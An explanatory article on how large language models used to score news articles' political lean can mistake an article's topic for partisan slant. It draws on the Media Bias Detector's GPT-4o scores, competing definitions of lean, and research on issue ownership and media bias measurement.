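# Partisan mis-coding by language models: reading an article's topic as its political lean

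## What does a model label when it labels political lean?

Researchers now use large language models (LLMs) to score news articles by political lean, usually on a scale from left to right or from Democratic to Republican. Partisan mis-coding is a measurement error in which the model gives a partisan score to an article that favours neither side, because people associate the article's subject with one party. A model might score an even-handed report on racial justice as left-leaning, for example, and one on border crossings as right-leaning. Researchers define "lean" differently, so they do not all agree that such a score is wrong.

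### From article to score

A researcher first writes a codebook, which contains the definitions and rules that coders have to apply. Human coders use the codebook as a manual, while a model receives it as part of the prompt. Software pastes the codebook and one article into the prompt, the model generates a reply, and a few lines of code extract the label from that reply. A model used this way is called an LLM annotator.

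Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, give a worked example from a project on political violence in Pakistan. Each category has a name, a one-sentence definition, notes on what does and does not belong in it, and sample texts. For instance, a clash counts as a riot only if neither group is a state force. The model was given a short report about schoolboys who demonstrated for a detained student's release until scuffles and firing broke out with Rangers, a paramilitary force. It returned the label for a violent political demonstration and added an explanation, despite instructions in the prompt to leave one out. The program kept the first valid label and ignored the rest.

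Prompts for news articles can be even plainer. In *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, Bermejo, Gago and colleagues (2025) asked each model five questions about Spanish local news. One was whether the article criticised the municipal government, with 1 for yes, 0 for no and 99 for unsure. A prompt for political lean has the same form, with a question and a list of permitted answers, such as whole numbers from −2 (strongly left) to 2 (strongly right).

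Researchers usually average article scores by outlet, topic or month and compare the averages, as the University of Pennsylvania's Media Bias Detector does for large US outlets. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched eight leading journals for papers that used LLMs as measuring instruments. They found 27, with 50 separate measurement tasks, and the model's output was most often used in the main analysis, so errors in the labels affect the findings. Averaging cancels random errors but not systematic ones. If every article about policing gets a score slightly too far left, an outlet that covers policing heavily will look further left than it is.

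### Why researchers handed the work to models

Researchers were drawn to language models because they could label large amounts of text cheaply, and early results suggested that quality would not suffer. In 2023 the usual cheap alternative to trained coders was crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave the same codebooks to crowd workers and to the version of ChatGPT then available, for 6,183 tweets and news articles. Measured against trained research assistants, ChatGPT was more accurate than the crowd workers by about 25 percentage points on average, at about a thirtieth of the cost. But on one task, deciding whether new tweets concerned content moderation, it matched the assistants only 59% of the time.

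Bermejo and colleagues later repeated the comparison on full-length articles, using students at a Spanish university instead of the crowd. All four models beat the students on all five questions. Collecting the students' answers on 210 articles took about 98 days, while the models finished within minutes. In an earlier run on the same collection, a model had processed nearly 22,000 articles in under two days for US$96. No team of human coders can work at that price, which explains why the method spread before researchers had agreed on how to check it.

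By autumn 2026, researchers were comparing models with better-qualified humans. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 political science studies. They gave the same codebooks to 13 models, 165 crowd workers and themselves, three PhD students. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. On the seven tasks where the students agreed best, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven, the students averaged 0.28 and those same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Crowd workers did worse than the models on both sets.

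That is good evidence that current models can apply a codebook about as consistently as an attentive reader can. It doesn't show that they match a practised team, because the three students neither trained together nor discussed hard cases. The 14 concepts included taxes, negative campaigning and gun control, but not the political lean of a news article. A coder can label several of those concepts mostly by recognising the subject, but relying on the subject to label political lean can lead to errors.

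### Five properties of one story

Suppose a city council votes on police oversight. The first sentence below reports the vote plainly, and each of the others changes one property of that report to help show what a score for lean might reflect.

| What changes | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain report) | The city council voted 6–3 on Tuesday to create a civilian board that will review complaints against police officers. |
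| Topic | The city council voted 6–3 on Tuesday to create a civilian board that will review complaints about water bills. |
| Tone | After hours of shouting and tears, an exhausted city council voted 6–3 on Tuesday to create a civilian board that will review complaints against police officers. |
| Issue stance | The city council voted 6–3 on Tuesday, and rightly so, to create a civilian board that will review complaints against police officers. |
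| Party support | The city council, which Democrats run far better than Republicans ever did, voted 6–3 on Tuesday to create a civilian board that will review complaints against police officers. |

Topic is what a text is about, regardless of what the text says about it. Tone is how positive or negative the text sounds overall. Issue stance is the position it takes for or against a policy, cause or movement. Party support is how favourably or unfavourably it treats a party, its politicians or its policies as such. The sentence that praises the Democrats shows party support without saying whether the board is a good idea, while the sentence that calls the vote the right decision takes an issue stance without mentioning a party.

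Tone and stance are easy to confuse, and older software often measured tone as a stand-in for stance. In an example from *Stance Detection* (2023), "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", the tone is cheerful but the stance towards Trump is hostile. A third measure, topic sentiment, is how positive or negative a text is towards one topic or person in it, which can differ from the tone of the whole text. Models can distinguish at least some of these. Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025), in *Stay Tuned*, found that LLMs could identify a tweet's stance towards one presidential candidate even when the tweet also mentioned the other. However, a tweet about a named politician is much easier to label than a long article about an issue.

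Political lean, the fifth property, has no row in the table. It is a score that places a text between two parties or between left and right, and a coder has to derive it from the other properties using a rule in the codebook. If only party support counts, the sentence praising the Democrats is the only one of the five that leans. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) uses a broader rule in a prompt, defining left-leaning news as news that strongly aligns with liberal or progressive thought or policy agendas. Under that definition, the sentence with "rightly so" probably leans left too, since Americans associate police oversight more with Democrats. The codebook in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) emphasizes the author's own framing and excludes the views of people the author only quotes, so a plain report that quotes an angry activist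 would stay at the centre.

The plain report is the hard case because it contains no praise or recommendations, but its topic has a partisan association that water bills lack. The police sentence and the water sentence are identical except for their topic, so if a model consistently scores them differently, the topic must be the reason.

### Articles and outlets

Many political labels apply to news outlets rather than individual articles. Ad Fontes Media, a US company that rates news sources, computes an outlet's rating as a weighted composite of the ratings of its articles and shows. Its competitor AllSides rates both outlets and single articles; according to *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026), in-house experts settle both kinds of label over several rounds of review. An outlet can also be rated without using any of its articles. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *LLMs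 Left, right, and center*, gave GPT-4 only the web addresses of news sites. Its ratings correlated at 0.89 with those of the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check, although it returned no rating for about two thirds of the sites. Because GPT-4 was given no articles, it must have relied on each outlet's reputation, as reflected in its training text.

Researchers who needed labelled articles in bulk have often copied the outlet's label onto every article it published. Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, checked this shortcut on 34,737 articles from AllSides and found that only 3.11% carried a different label from their outlet. That figure may understate how often articles differ from their outlet, because AllSides picks articles to show how each side covers current disputes and so may include little routine neutral reporting. *Context in Informational Bias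 Detection* (2020) uses articles from Fox News, the *New York Times* and HuffPost, and human annotators rated many from each outlet as centrist. AllSides reviewers also noted that bias varied by article when they reviewed one left-leaning outlet in December 2025. Copying the outlet's label would mark even a plain council report in a partisan newspaper as partisan.

Even the middle of the scale is ambiguous. In Baly and colleagues' data, "center" means that an article has a centrist ideology, which excludes sports reports. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* uses the middle of the scale for articles without ideological bias. The report on water bills fits this second definition, but under the first it may not belong anywhere on the scale.

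### Instructions alone, or further training

Most researchers use LLM annotators zero-shot, giving the model instructions but no labelled examples. A few-shot prompt adds a handful of examples. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on texts that humans have already labelled.

The choice matters because a zero-shot annotator can interpret a label only from the codebook's wording and what it learned in training. Halterman and Keith give the example of "protest". One research project counts rallies in support of a person or policy as protests and another explicitly excludes them, so a model that relies on the everyday sense of the word will be wrong for at least one of the two. "Left-leaning" is surely no better defined in everyday use. Yet in 29 of the 50 tasks that Desai and colleagues examined, the researchers named their concept in a word or short phrase without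 defining it. Only four tasks included detailed criteria in the prompt.

A fuller codebook helps, but only to a limited extent. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine models on labelling toxic and hateful posts, where definitions also vary from project to project, and found that improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial mistakes. Fine-tuning can help more. It raised performance by up to 55% for the small open models of 2024 that Halterman and Keith studied, and Griswold and colleagues also found that it worked better than elaborate prompting. Newer models start from a higher base, so gains of that size may no longer be typical. Fine-tuning also teaches a model to reproduce the labels in its examples, so if human coders scored articles' political lean by topic, the model will learn to do the same.

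### Repeatable and right

A label is reliable if repeating the work gives the same result, and valid if it measures what the researcher set out to measure. Models' labels are very reliable. In tests by Gilardi and colleagues, two runs of ChatGPT at a low-randomness setting gave the same label 97% of the time, compared with 79% for two trained assistants.

Close agreement between a model's runs doesn't show that its scores measure what they are meant to measure. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, had a model score 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation for concern about the risks of AI. The organisations behind those submissions had also answered survey questions on the same concerns. Five runs of the model agreed almost perfectly, with coefficients above 0.99, but the correlations between the model's scores and the survey answers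 ranged from 0.03 to 0.18. Some of that gap may not be the model's error, because organisations express themselves differently in public documents and in questionnaires.

A mismatch with human labels also doesn't establish where the error lies. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, treat the codebook and the model together as the measuring instrument. They trace disagreements to a model that fails to apply a clear rule, a codebook that leaves the rule unclear, or human labels that the codebook does not support. They cite a codebook on how politicians claim credit for European summits. Its original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while outsiders working from the published text reached about 0.43. Part of the rule was apparently never written down, so a zero-shot model working from the same text would not have it.

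Suppose a model scores the plain police report at −1, moderately left, on every one of a hundred runs. The score is perfectly reliable, but nobody can judge whether it is valid until the codebook specifies how to score an article whose only partisan feature is its topic.

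## What happens when an article is about an issue and not a party?

The best-documented case comes from the Media Bias Detector, a University of Pennsylvania project that scores the coverage of large US news outlets. Its builders noticed that their model gave partisan scores to articles that neither praised nor criticised a party. They described this in two papers and on their website, but the descriptions don't quite agree. They also published a few scores with the reasons the model generated for them, so readers can compare the two.

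### How the Media Bias Detector scores an article

*The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of more than 140,000 articles that ten outlets published in 2024. The outlets range from HuffPost and the *Guardian* on the left to Fox News and Breitbart on the right, with the Associated Press and the *Wall Street Journal* among those in between. Five times a day, software records each outlet's homepage and ranks the articles by prominence, and the model scores the top 20. More than half of the collection is about politics, but the model also scores articles about sports, celebrities and storms.

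GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, assigns each article's lean. The team did not try other companies' models, so the evidence covers only this model, which is now old. It labels one article at a time, zero-shot. The software does not give it the outlet's name, and a cleaning step deletes that name from the article unless it is part of the story.

Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) had already printed the whole prompt in a preprint, also called *The Media Bias Detector*. The prompt asks whether the article supports the Democratic or the Republican party "within the U.S. political context", and explains that this can mean supporting a party's viewpoints, politicians or policies. The model must first write a short paragraph on how the article supports one party or the other, then give a whole number from −5 (strong support for Democrats) to 5 (strong support for Republicans), with 0 for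 no clear lean.

The order matters because a language model generates its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. By the time GPT-4o produces the number, the paragraph is already part of that text. If the paragraph links the article's subject to a party, the link can affect the number. (The prompt mentions the option of no clear lean only in the instruction for the number, not in the one for the paragraph, which may invite partisan readings.)

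Researchers call this technique chain-of-thought prompting. The team expected it to make the scores more consistent, and they do seem consistent. When Haider and colleagues ran the prompt five times on 50 articles, the lean scores from different runs correlated at 0.99 on average, and 35 articles got the same score every time. So an odd-looking score from this system is probably not an accident of one run.

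### What the builders noticed

Both versions of the paper define lean as the extent to which an article aligns, explicitly or implicitly, with the "viewpoints, policies, or concerns" of Republicans versus Democrats. A plain report can match a party's concerns simply by covering something its voters worry about, so this definition allows scores based on topic. But the prompt given to GPT-4o lists viewpoints, politicians and policies, not concerns, and it is hard to see how a report could support a party's viewpoint without expressing one.

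The team explains that an article's lean can be overt, as when it criticises a party, or subtler, as when its topic or perspective fits one party's preferences better. For example, they write that GPT-4o "tends to" give Democratic scores to articles that back social justice movements, including ones that neither endorse nor criticise a party. They think this happens because these issues are more explicitly associated with the Democrats than with the Republicans.

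This remark doesn't settle whether GPT-4o scored the articles by topic or by stance. The articles support a movement, so they take a stance on an issue, but they don't support a party. In the story about the city council, they correspond to the sentence that calls the vote the right decision, not to the plain report. Yet the team's reasons concern the issue and its associations, not the position the articles take on it. An article attacking a social justice movement would be about the same issue. GPT-4o would score that article as Democratic if it went by topic alone, and as Republican if it went by stance.

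The paper's only indication of how often this happens is the phrase "tends to." It does not report how many of the 140,000 articles got a score this way or how large those scores were. The remark appears in the passage that defines lean, as an illustration of what the concept covers, and the team does not list it among the method's limitations.

The team has released its data, so someone could probably produce a rough count of how often the model reads an article's topic as its lean. GPT-4o also marked whether each sentence of an article refers to Democrats, Republicans, both or neither. A researcher could pick out the articles in which no sentence refers to a party but the lean score is not 0, then read the reasons for those scores. The count would miss some cases, because the instructions treat a sentence about a party's policies as a reference to the party. A model that links border policy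 to Republicans might mark a sentence about border policy as a reference to them, which would leave the article out of the count.

The project's website goes further than the paper. According to the glossary on the Media Bias Detector's *Methodology* page, lean does not necessarily mean that an article is "pro" a party, because the topic may simply interest one party's supporters more. The glossary gives the example of reproductive rights, where GPT tends to code stories as Democratic because Democratic voters are more likely to share these concerns, even if the stories don't mention a party or advocate its policies. Unlike the remark on social justice, this explanation doesn't require the article to support anything, so it could also cover the plain council report. But the entry includes no article, score or count. Further down the same page, the team defines lean more narrowly, as support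 for a party's viewpoints, politicians or policies.

*MEDIA BIAS DETECTOR* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper on the tool, contains the earlier and broader of the two papers' accounts. Most of the team later worked on the *Science Advances* paper. They concluded from the model's explanations that it draws on associations from its training data as well as on the article. They say it links climate change and women's healthcare to Democrats, and immigration and crime to Republicans, "regardless of the specific arguments presented in the article". They list this as a limitation and warn that such associations may shift over time. If they are right, an article arguing for more immigration could still score as Republican, but they give no example or numbers.

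### Ten articles and the model's reasons

Individual labels are more informative than these general statements. The supplement to the preprint contains ten labelled articles from August 1–12, 2024. GPT-4o scored each article's text and headline separately for lean and tone, and gave a reason for every score. The table shows all ten articles and one of the headlines. The last column names the property on which the lean score seems to be based, judging by GPT-4o's stated reason.

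| Piece | Lean | Tone | What carries the lean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News report on an Olympian's pride in her country | +3 | +5 | Topic, and the outlet's name |
| Breitbart headline on a court ruling about migrant buses | +4 | 0 | Topic |
| Breitbart report under that headline | +4 | +4 | Party support |
| *Guardian* opinion piece on riots in Britain | −5 | −2 | Issue stance |
| *USA Today* report on Kamala Harris's nomination | −4 | +1 | Party support |
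| Breitbart piece in which a Trump spokeswoman attacks the Harris–Walz ticket | +5 | −4 | Party support |
| *USA Today* report on Paul Whelan, a prisoner whom Russia released | −1 | −2 | Party support, slight |
| *Washington Post* analysis of Richard Nixon's farewell speech | +1 | +2 | Party support, slight |
| Associated Press analysis of Israeli strikes in Beirut and Tehran | 0 | −4 | Nothing |
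| Associated Press report on a Turkish Olympic shooter | 0 | +4 | Nothing |
| *USA Today* report on the actor Vince Vaughn and his family | 0 | +5 | Nothing |

The three articles that scored 0 include one of the gloomiest in the set and one of the most cheerful, so tone does not explain the lean scores. Party support explains most of the other scores. For example, the Whelan report scored −1 because it included criticism of Donald Trump's handling of the case and credited Joe Biden's efforts. The articles relevant to this section are the Fox report, the Breitbart headline and the *Guardian* piece.

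The Fox report is about the beach volleyball player Kerri Walsh Jennings and what competing for the United States meant to her. GPT-4o classified it as a news report. It justified the +3 by citing patriotism, national pride and the importance of representing the country, which it described as themes often associated with Republican viewpoints. It cited no politician or policy. The article barely takes a stance on any issue, unless pride in one's country counts as an issue, and many Democrats share that pride.

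Besides patriotism, GPT-4o's stated reason cites the article's inclusion of Fox News Digital, an outlet "known for its conservative leanings". The cleaning step keeps an outlet's name when it is part of the story, and it apparently kept this one, perhaps because Walsh Jennings gave Fox an interview. So nobody can tell how much of the +3 comes from the theme and how much from the outlet's reputation. The headline also mentions patriotism, but it got only +1, and the reason given for that score doesn't mention Fox. The outlet's name might explain the gap, or the full text might just contain more patriotism than the headline.

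This article may not be an exception. One of the three doctoral students who checked a sample of 50 labels for the preprint complained about "things that had nothing to do with politics getting a non-zero lean".

The Breitbart headline is a cleaner case because GPT-4o's reason for the lean score doesn't rely on the outlet. The headline reported that New York's Supreme Court had ruled that Texas could continue busing migrants to New York City. GPT-4o scored its tone 0 because it stated the outcome of a court ruling without emotionally charged language. The model scored its lean +4 on the grounds that Texas has Republican leaders, New York is a Democrat-led city, and Republicans generally support the policy while Democrats criticise it. These points are true of the policy but don't depend on how Breitbart worded the headline. Any outlet reporting the ruling would have had to mention Texas,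 New York and the buses, so the same reason would apply to its headline.

The ruling was a victory for a Republican governor, so a headline announcing it is good news for his side, but that is a fact about the event rather than a political slant in the headline. A headline about a defeat in court would have been just as factual, and it would be useful to know whether GPT-4o would have scored it towards the Democrats.

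Because headlines are short, the team adds the article's category, topic and subtopic to the prompt. For this headline, these were politics, immigration and government action. GPT-4o was therefore given the topic before the headline, which makes headlines a poor guide to how it treats full articles.

The text of the Breitbart article also scored +4, but for different reasons. According to GPT-4o, it celebrates legal victories for the governor, Greg Abbott, portrays him favourably and stresses his opposition to the Biden administration's border policies. Few people would dispute that this is party support. A researcher who saw only the two numbers could not tell that this score is based on what the writer wrote and the other on who favours the policy.

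Unlike the other two, the *Guardian* piece argues for a position. Remona Aly wrote it after the riots that followed the killing of three girls in Southport, a town in the north of England. She condemns racism, Islamophobia and the far right, and calls for accountability. She takes a strong stance on an issue, but no American party is involved. GPT-4o itself made the link to a party, scoring the piece −5 on the grounds that condemning these things aligns with the Democrats' stance on diversity, inclusion and hate speech.

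GPT-4o was arguably following its instructions, which were to judge in the US context and to count support for a party's viewpoints as support for the party. The size of the column's score is harder to defend. The *USA Today* report on Kamala Harris's nomination got −4, which GPT-4o explained by citing her backing from prominent Democrats, her record donations and the report's criticism of Trump. GPT-4o therefore rated a column about British riots as more Democratic than a report that, by the model's own account, promotes the party's presidential candidate. The column's headline got −2.

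Of the ten articles, Aly's column best matches the remark about social justice, because it supports a cause but no party. An article from outside the ten falls somewhere between her column and the Fox report. It is about a power company that had promised to stop burning coal, and Haider and colleagues included it, with a score of −3, in their instructions for the people who checked the labels. They explain that the article focuses on environmental justice, clean energy and criticism of corporate inaction, which align with Democratic values. Criticising corporate inaction is a mild stance on an issue, while environmental justice and clean energy are topics.

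GPT-4o does not tie every article to a party. It gave the report on the Turkish shooter 0 because the article was purely about sport. That report, like the one on Walsh Jennings, was warm and admiring and about an Olympian, so the Olympics cannot explain the +3 for hers. GPT-4o also gave 0 to the analysis of the strikes in Beirut and Tehran, because the article was about geopolitics and not US domestic politics. The *Guardian* column was not about US politics either, yet its score was different. The most likely reason is that the column takes a side and the analysis of the strikes does not.

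The article about the strikes is also some evidence that a charged topic alone is not enough to produce a partisan score. Americans disagree about Israel partly along party lines, but the article still scored 0. GPT-4o might also have linked Vaughn's speech about putting his family first to Republican values as readily as an athlete's patriotism, but it didn't. It makes some of these associations and not others, and ten articles are too few to show when it makes them. They also can't be used to estimate how often it does so, because the team does not explain how it chose them.

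GPT-4o wrote all of these reasons before it produced a score, so they may well have influenced the score, but they do not prove that it would have been different without them. To establish that patriotism raised the Fox score, someone would have to remove the patriotic passages and the outlet's name, one at a time, and score the article again each time. The team called the paragraphs explanations of the model's decision in the preprint, but changed this in the journal version to summaries of the article's lean, which is a safer description.

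### GPT-4o's summary of its own reasons

In the preprint, Haider and colleagues also looked beyond single cases. They divided the scale into five ranges and drew 50 articles at random from each. For each group, they gave GPT-4o the reasons it had written for the 50 articles and asked it to summarise what the articles had in common, without telling it the range.

The summary for each of the four partisan ranges starts with the treatment of parties and politicians or soon reaches it. For instance, the most Democratic articles (−5 and −4) criticise Republicans and praise Democrats, and the most Republican ones (4 and 5) do the reverse. GPT-4o then listed issue stances, which are consistent with the remark about social justice. For the most Democratic group, it listed advocacy for LGBTQ+ rights, racial justice and environmental reform, as well as favourable coverage of Black Lives Matter and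 climate activism. For the most Republican group, it listed opposition to progressive movements on gender and reproductive rights.

In the two moderate ranges, some entries describe subjects rather than positions. Articles at −3 and −2 share a "focus on environmental and climate issues", and articles at 2 and 3 cover "Republican base issues", such as gun rights and immigration. These entries, the Fox report and the coal article would all fit a pattern in which topic alone moves a score by two or three points and a stance or open support for a party moves it further, but the Breitbart headline, at +4, would not. The wording is also too vague to support much, because GPT-4o added to the environmental entry that the coverage aligns with Democratic priorities, which could describe either a subject or a position.

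GPT-4o wrote each reason to accompany a partisan score, so a summary of the reasons for Democratic scores was bound to sound Democratic, whether or not the scores were right. The team was impressed with how well these themes matched the political spectrum, but a good match was therefore likely from the start. The summary also contains no counts, so a theme in it might come from 40 of the 50 reasons or from 3.

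GPT-4o may also have left some articles out of its summary. A random draw from the middle range, −1 to 1, should include plenty of sport, entertainment and weather, but the summary for that range mentions none of these. It describes legal trouble and infighting among Republicans, balanced reporting on both parties, and humanitarian aid. Either the 50 articles happened to be almost all political, or GPT-4o skipped the ones that had nothing to do with politics. The journal article no longer refers to the exercise.

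## When is a label based on topic an error?

A label is an error only if it differs from the one the codebook requires when applied correctly. A score of −1 for the plain report on the police board is therefore wrong under some codebooks and right under others.

### Three definitions and four articles

Three definitions of political lean are in use. Under the party definition, an article leans only if it treats a party or its politicians well or badly. Budak, Goel and Rao (2016) used this definition in *Fair and Balanced?* when they asked readers how positive or negative an article was towards each party's members. The viewpoint definition also counts support for what a party believes or wants to do, even if the article never mentions the party. The Media Bias Detector's prompt uses this definition. Under the concerns definition, which is the broadest, an article leans if it deals with something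 that one party's supporters care about more than the other's do. The Detector's builders give a similar reason why GPT-4o scores articles that support social justice movements as Democratic.

Here is what each definition requires for four imaginary articles.

| Article | Party definition | Viewpoint definition | Concerns definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral report on a racial-justice march | 0 | 0 | Democratic |
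| Article praising the march | 0 | Democratic | Democratic |
| Neutral report on border crossings | 0 | 0 | Republican |
| Article praising a climate law that both parties passed | 0 | 0 or Democratic | Democratic |

The two neutral reports are the clearest tests. Giving them partisan scores is an error under the party and viewpoint definitions, while giving them 0 is an error under the concerns definition. The errors are also in opposite political directions, so a model that scores by topic doesn't necessarily favour one side overall.

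The article praising the march takes an issue stance, and the model applied the viewpoint definition correctly when it scored the article as Democratic. Someone who objects to that score is therefore objecting to the definition. The score depends on background knowledge that Democrats are more likely to support the march's cause, which the article may not mention. Coders who use the viewpoint definition therefore need background knowledge about the parties, but they can apply it only to articles that take a position.

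Praise for the climate law is harder to score. Republicans voted for the law too, which suggests a 0. But Democrats generally support climate legislation more, so a coder who goes by the parties' usual positions instead of the vote will score the article as Democratic. A codebook could settle this by counting a viewpoint as partisan only if the other party mostly opposes it. Without such a rule, two careful coders could give the article different scores without either being wrong.

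The definition that Haider and colleagues use covers both viewpoints and concerns, but they don't explain which prevails when the two conflict. For example, an article that argues for letting more migrants across the border is about a Republican concern, but its position is closer to the Democrats' viewpoint. When Haider and colleagues present their results, they describe lean only as support for viewpoints and policies. A partisan score for a neutral border report would therefore be right under their definition but wrong under their description of the results.

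### The case for counting topic

Political scientists use the term "issue ownership" for the link between a party and an issue. Petrocik (1996), in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case Study*, proposed that candidates emphasise the issues on which they have an advantage, and that voters prefer candidates with a reputation for handling the problems that worry them. In this view, a campaign is partly a contest over which problems voters have in mind. Petrocik compared news reports, voters' accounts of the most important problems, and votes in presidential elections from 1960 to 1992. He found that candidates emphasised different problems, and that voters' concerns influenced their votes beyond the standard predictors.

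If that is right, an article that draws attention to a party's issue helps the party, even if the article is neutral. This is the best reason for treating topic as evidence of lean, but it depends on several premises, some better supported than others.

Parties seem to own some issues. *Partisan Priorities* (Egan, 2013) reports that Americans consistently name Republicans as better at handling national security and crime, and trust Democrats on education and the environment. In *Issue Ownership and Presidential Campaigning, 1952-2000*, Petrocik and colleagues (2003) make an exception for what they call performance issues, such as the economy, the conduct of officials and the country's security among other nations. On these, the advantage goes to whichever party can claim credit for good times or blame the other for bad ones. Because the two sources classify national security differently,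 a codebook that uses the concerns definition would need its own list of which party owns which issue.

Egan found that parties in power give the issues they own priority in lawmaking and spending, but that parties don't perform better on those issues or offer more popular policies. An article on failing schools is therefore about a Democratic priority, but it could easily embarrass the Democrats.

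The evidence that attention to an issue helps the party that owns it has become weaker. In a survey experiment published on the London School of Economics blog (LSE, 2022), researchers prompted some of their 1,009 American participants to think about one party's issues. People still believed in September 2019 that parties own issues, but the prompts significantly changed the voting intentions of pure independents only. Most partisans had presumably made up their minds already. More coverage of the border may therefore help Republicans, but only among a small part of the audience.

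The remaining premise is that news outlets choose their topics in a partisan way. Researchers call it selection bias when an outlet's choice of topics, events and perspectives, and of how prominently to cover them, favours one side. Framing bias lies in the details, words and context that journalists use once they have chosen a topic. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) reviews the many names that researchers use for these ideas (selection bias is also "gatekeeping bias"). Haider and colleagues illustrate selection bias with the *New York Times*, which ran ten front-page articles on Hillary Clinton's private email server in the eight days before the 2016 election. The choice to run ten articles would have mattered even if every one was accurate and even-handed.

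Researchers disagree about how often outlets select topics along party lines. Budak and colleagues found little such selection in online news from 2013. The shares of political coverage that the *New York Times* and Fox News gave to each of 14 topics correlated at 0.83. Across all the outlets studied, an outlet's lean predicted its coverage of only two topics, Democratic scandals and Republican scandals. Democratic scandals made up 4% of political articles in the *Times* and almost 10% on Fox.

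*Unpacking media bias in the growing divide between cable and network news* (Hosseinmardi, Wolken and colleagues, 2025) found much larger differences in topics on television between 2012 and 2022. Fox News gave disproportionate time to immigration, taxes and terrorism, and MSNBC to abortion and ethnicity. The two studies' results may differ because this one covers television or because it covers later years. Not every difference in topics has to be bias, and *Bias or Diversity?* (2023), a study of US headlines, treats diversity of perspective as a rival explanation.

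So selection bias exists, at least in some places, but it is a pattern across an outlet's articles, and the argument fails when applied to a single article. Suppose two newspapers print the same neutral agency report on border crossings, but one prints five such reports a day and the other prints one a month. The concerns definition gives the report the same Republican score in both, although only the first newspaper covers the border heavily. Haider and colleagues themselves define bias as a pattern across collections of articles. Researchers can measure selection by counting how many articles an outlet publishes on each topic, without adding the topic to every article's lean score.

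### The case against

The main objection to a lean score that includes topic is that readers can't tell whether topic or slant produced it. For example, two outlets might each publish 100 articles. The first publishes 50 neutral reports on policing, which the model scores at −1 because of their topic, and 50 on water bills, which it scores at 0. The second publishes 25 articles that praise Democrats, scored at −2 each, and 75 on water bills. Both outlets average −0.5, even though only the second favours a party.

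An outlet's mix of topics may affect real rankings. In Haider and colleagues' data, the *Wall Street Journal* appears to be the most neutral of the ten outlets. They suggest the likely reason is its heavy coverage of business and the economy, where articles tend to be less partisan. Budak and colleagues, who rated only political articles and asked only how those articles treated the parties, found the *Journal* relatively conservative. Their articles are from 2013 and the Detector's are from 2024, so the newspaper may have changed. But a score that doesn't move towards 0 with every report on interest rates would be more useful to a reader who wants to know how the *Journal* treats the parties.

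Researchers can separate topic from treatment afterwards by comparing outlets within one topic, if the model shifts every article on that topic by the same amount. If all environmental articles score two points too far left, the gap between the *New York Times* and Fox News on the environment is still correct. But a finding that the *Times* leans left on the environment may be wrong, because the zero point has moved. The shift also probably isn't constant, since GPT-4o linked one Olympian's story to Republican values and gave another Olympian's story a 0.

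The zero point also depends on which issues everyone is discussing. *Issue Ownership in Congressional Campaign Television Spots* covers 602 advertisements by Democratic and Republican candidates for Congress between 1980 and 2000. Candidates of each party spent more time on their own party's issues, but Democratic issues took up 59% of all issue discussion. A coder who judged lean by topic would probably have found that the typical advertisement leaned Democratic, even though the sample included Republican advertisements.

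Another objection is that the party associated with an issue can change. Republicans took ownership of taxation only in the 1970s, and the economy can help either party, depending on how it is doing. The correct topic-based score for an article would therefore depend on its date, while a model may apply the associations that were common when its developers collected its training text. This matters more for a study that covers a decade or longer than for a collection from a single year, though the 2019 survey suggests that ownership is fairly durable. The objection also applies to the viewpoint definition, because parties change their positions. It is therefore a stronger reason to date the rules in a codebook than to exclude topic.

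On balance, the case against counting topic toward lean is stronger when scoring single articles. Researchers can measure which topics an outlet chooses to cover separately and lose nothing, but if they mix that into the lean score, they may be unable to separate the two later.

### Word counts had the same problem

This confusion predates language models. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007) measured the slant of US newspapers by comparing their language with that of members of Congress. They found the 1,000 phrases that most clearly distinguished one party from the other in 2005 and calculated whether each newspaper's language was closer to the Republicans' or the Democrats'.

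Some of these phrases are different names for the same thing. Republicans called the tax on inheritances the "death tax" and Democrats called it the "estate tax", so a newspaper has to pick one, and its choice is informative. But the examples in Newswatch's *Slant of media is driven by audience, not owners* (2006) also include "nuclear power" on the Republican side, and "minimum wage" and "oil companies" on the Democratic side. These are ordinary names for subjects, and a reporter can hardly cover a vote on the minimum wage without using the words. A newspaper in a town with a nuclear plant would look more Republican than its reporters are.

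Gentzkow and Shapiro compared newspapers with one another rather than with an unbiased standard, so an error that affected all newspapers equally would not distort their comparison. But differences in topic affect some newspapers more than others.

In *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019) found that the recent rise in partisan speech in Congress came more from the parties using different words for the same topic than from their attention to different topics. They estimated how well a listener could guess a speaker's party from a short phrase, using speeches from 1873 to 2016, and sorted phrases into topics by hand. The finding gives some reassurance that word counts measure more than topic, but it covers only the rise in partisanship, and only in Congress, where politicians choose what to talk about more freely than reporters do.

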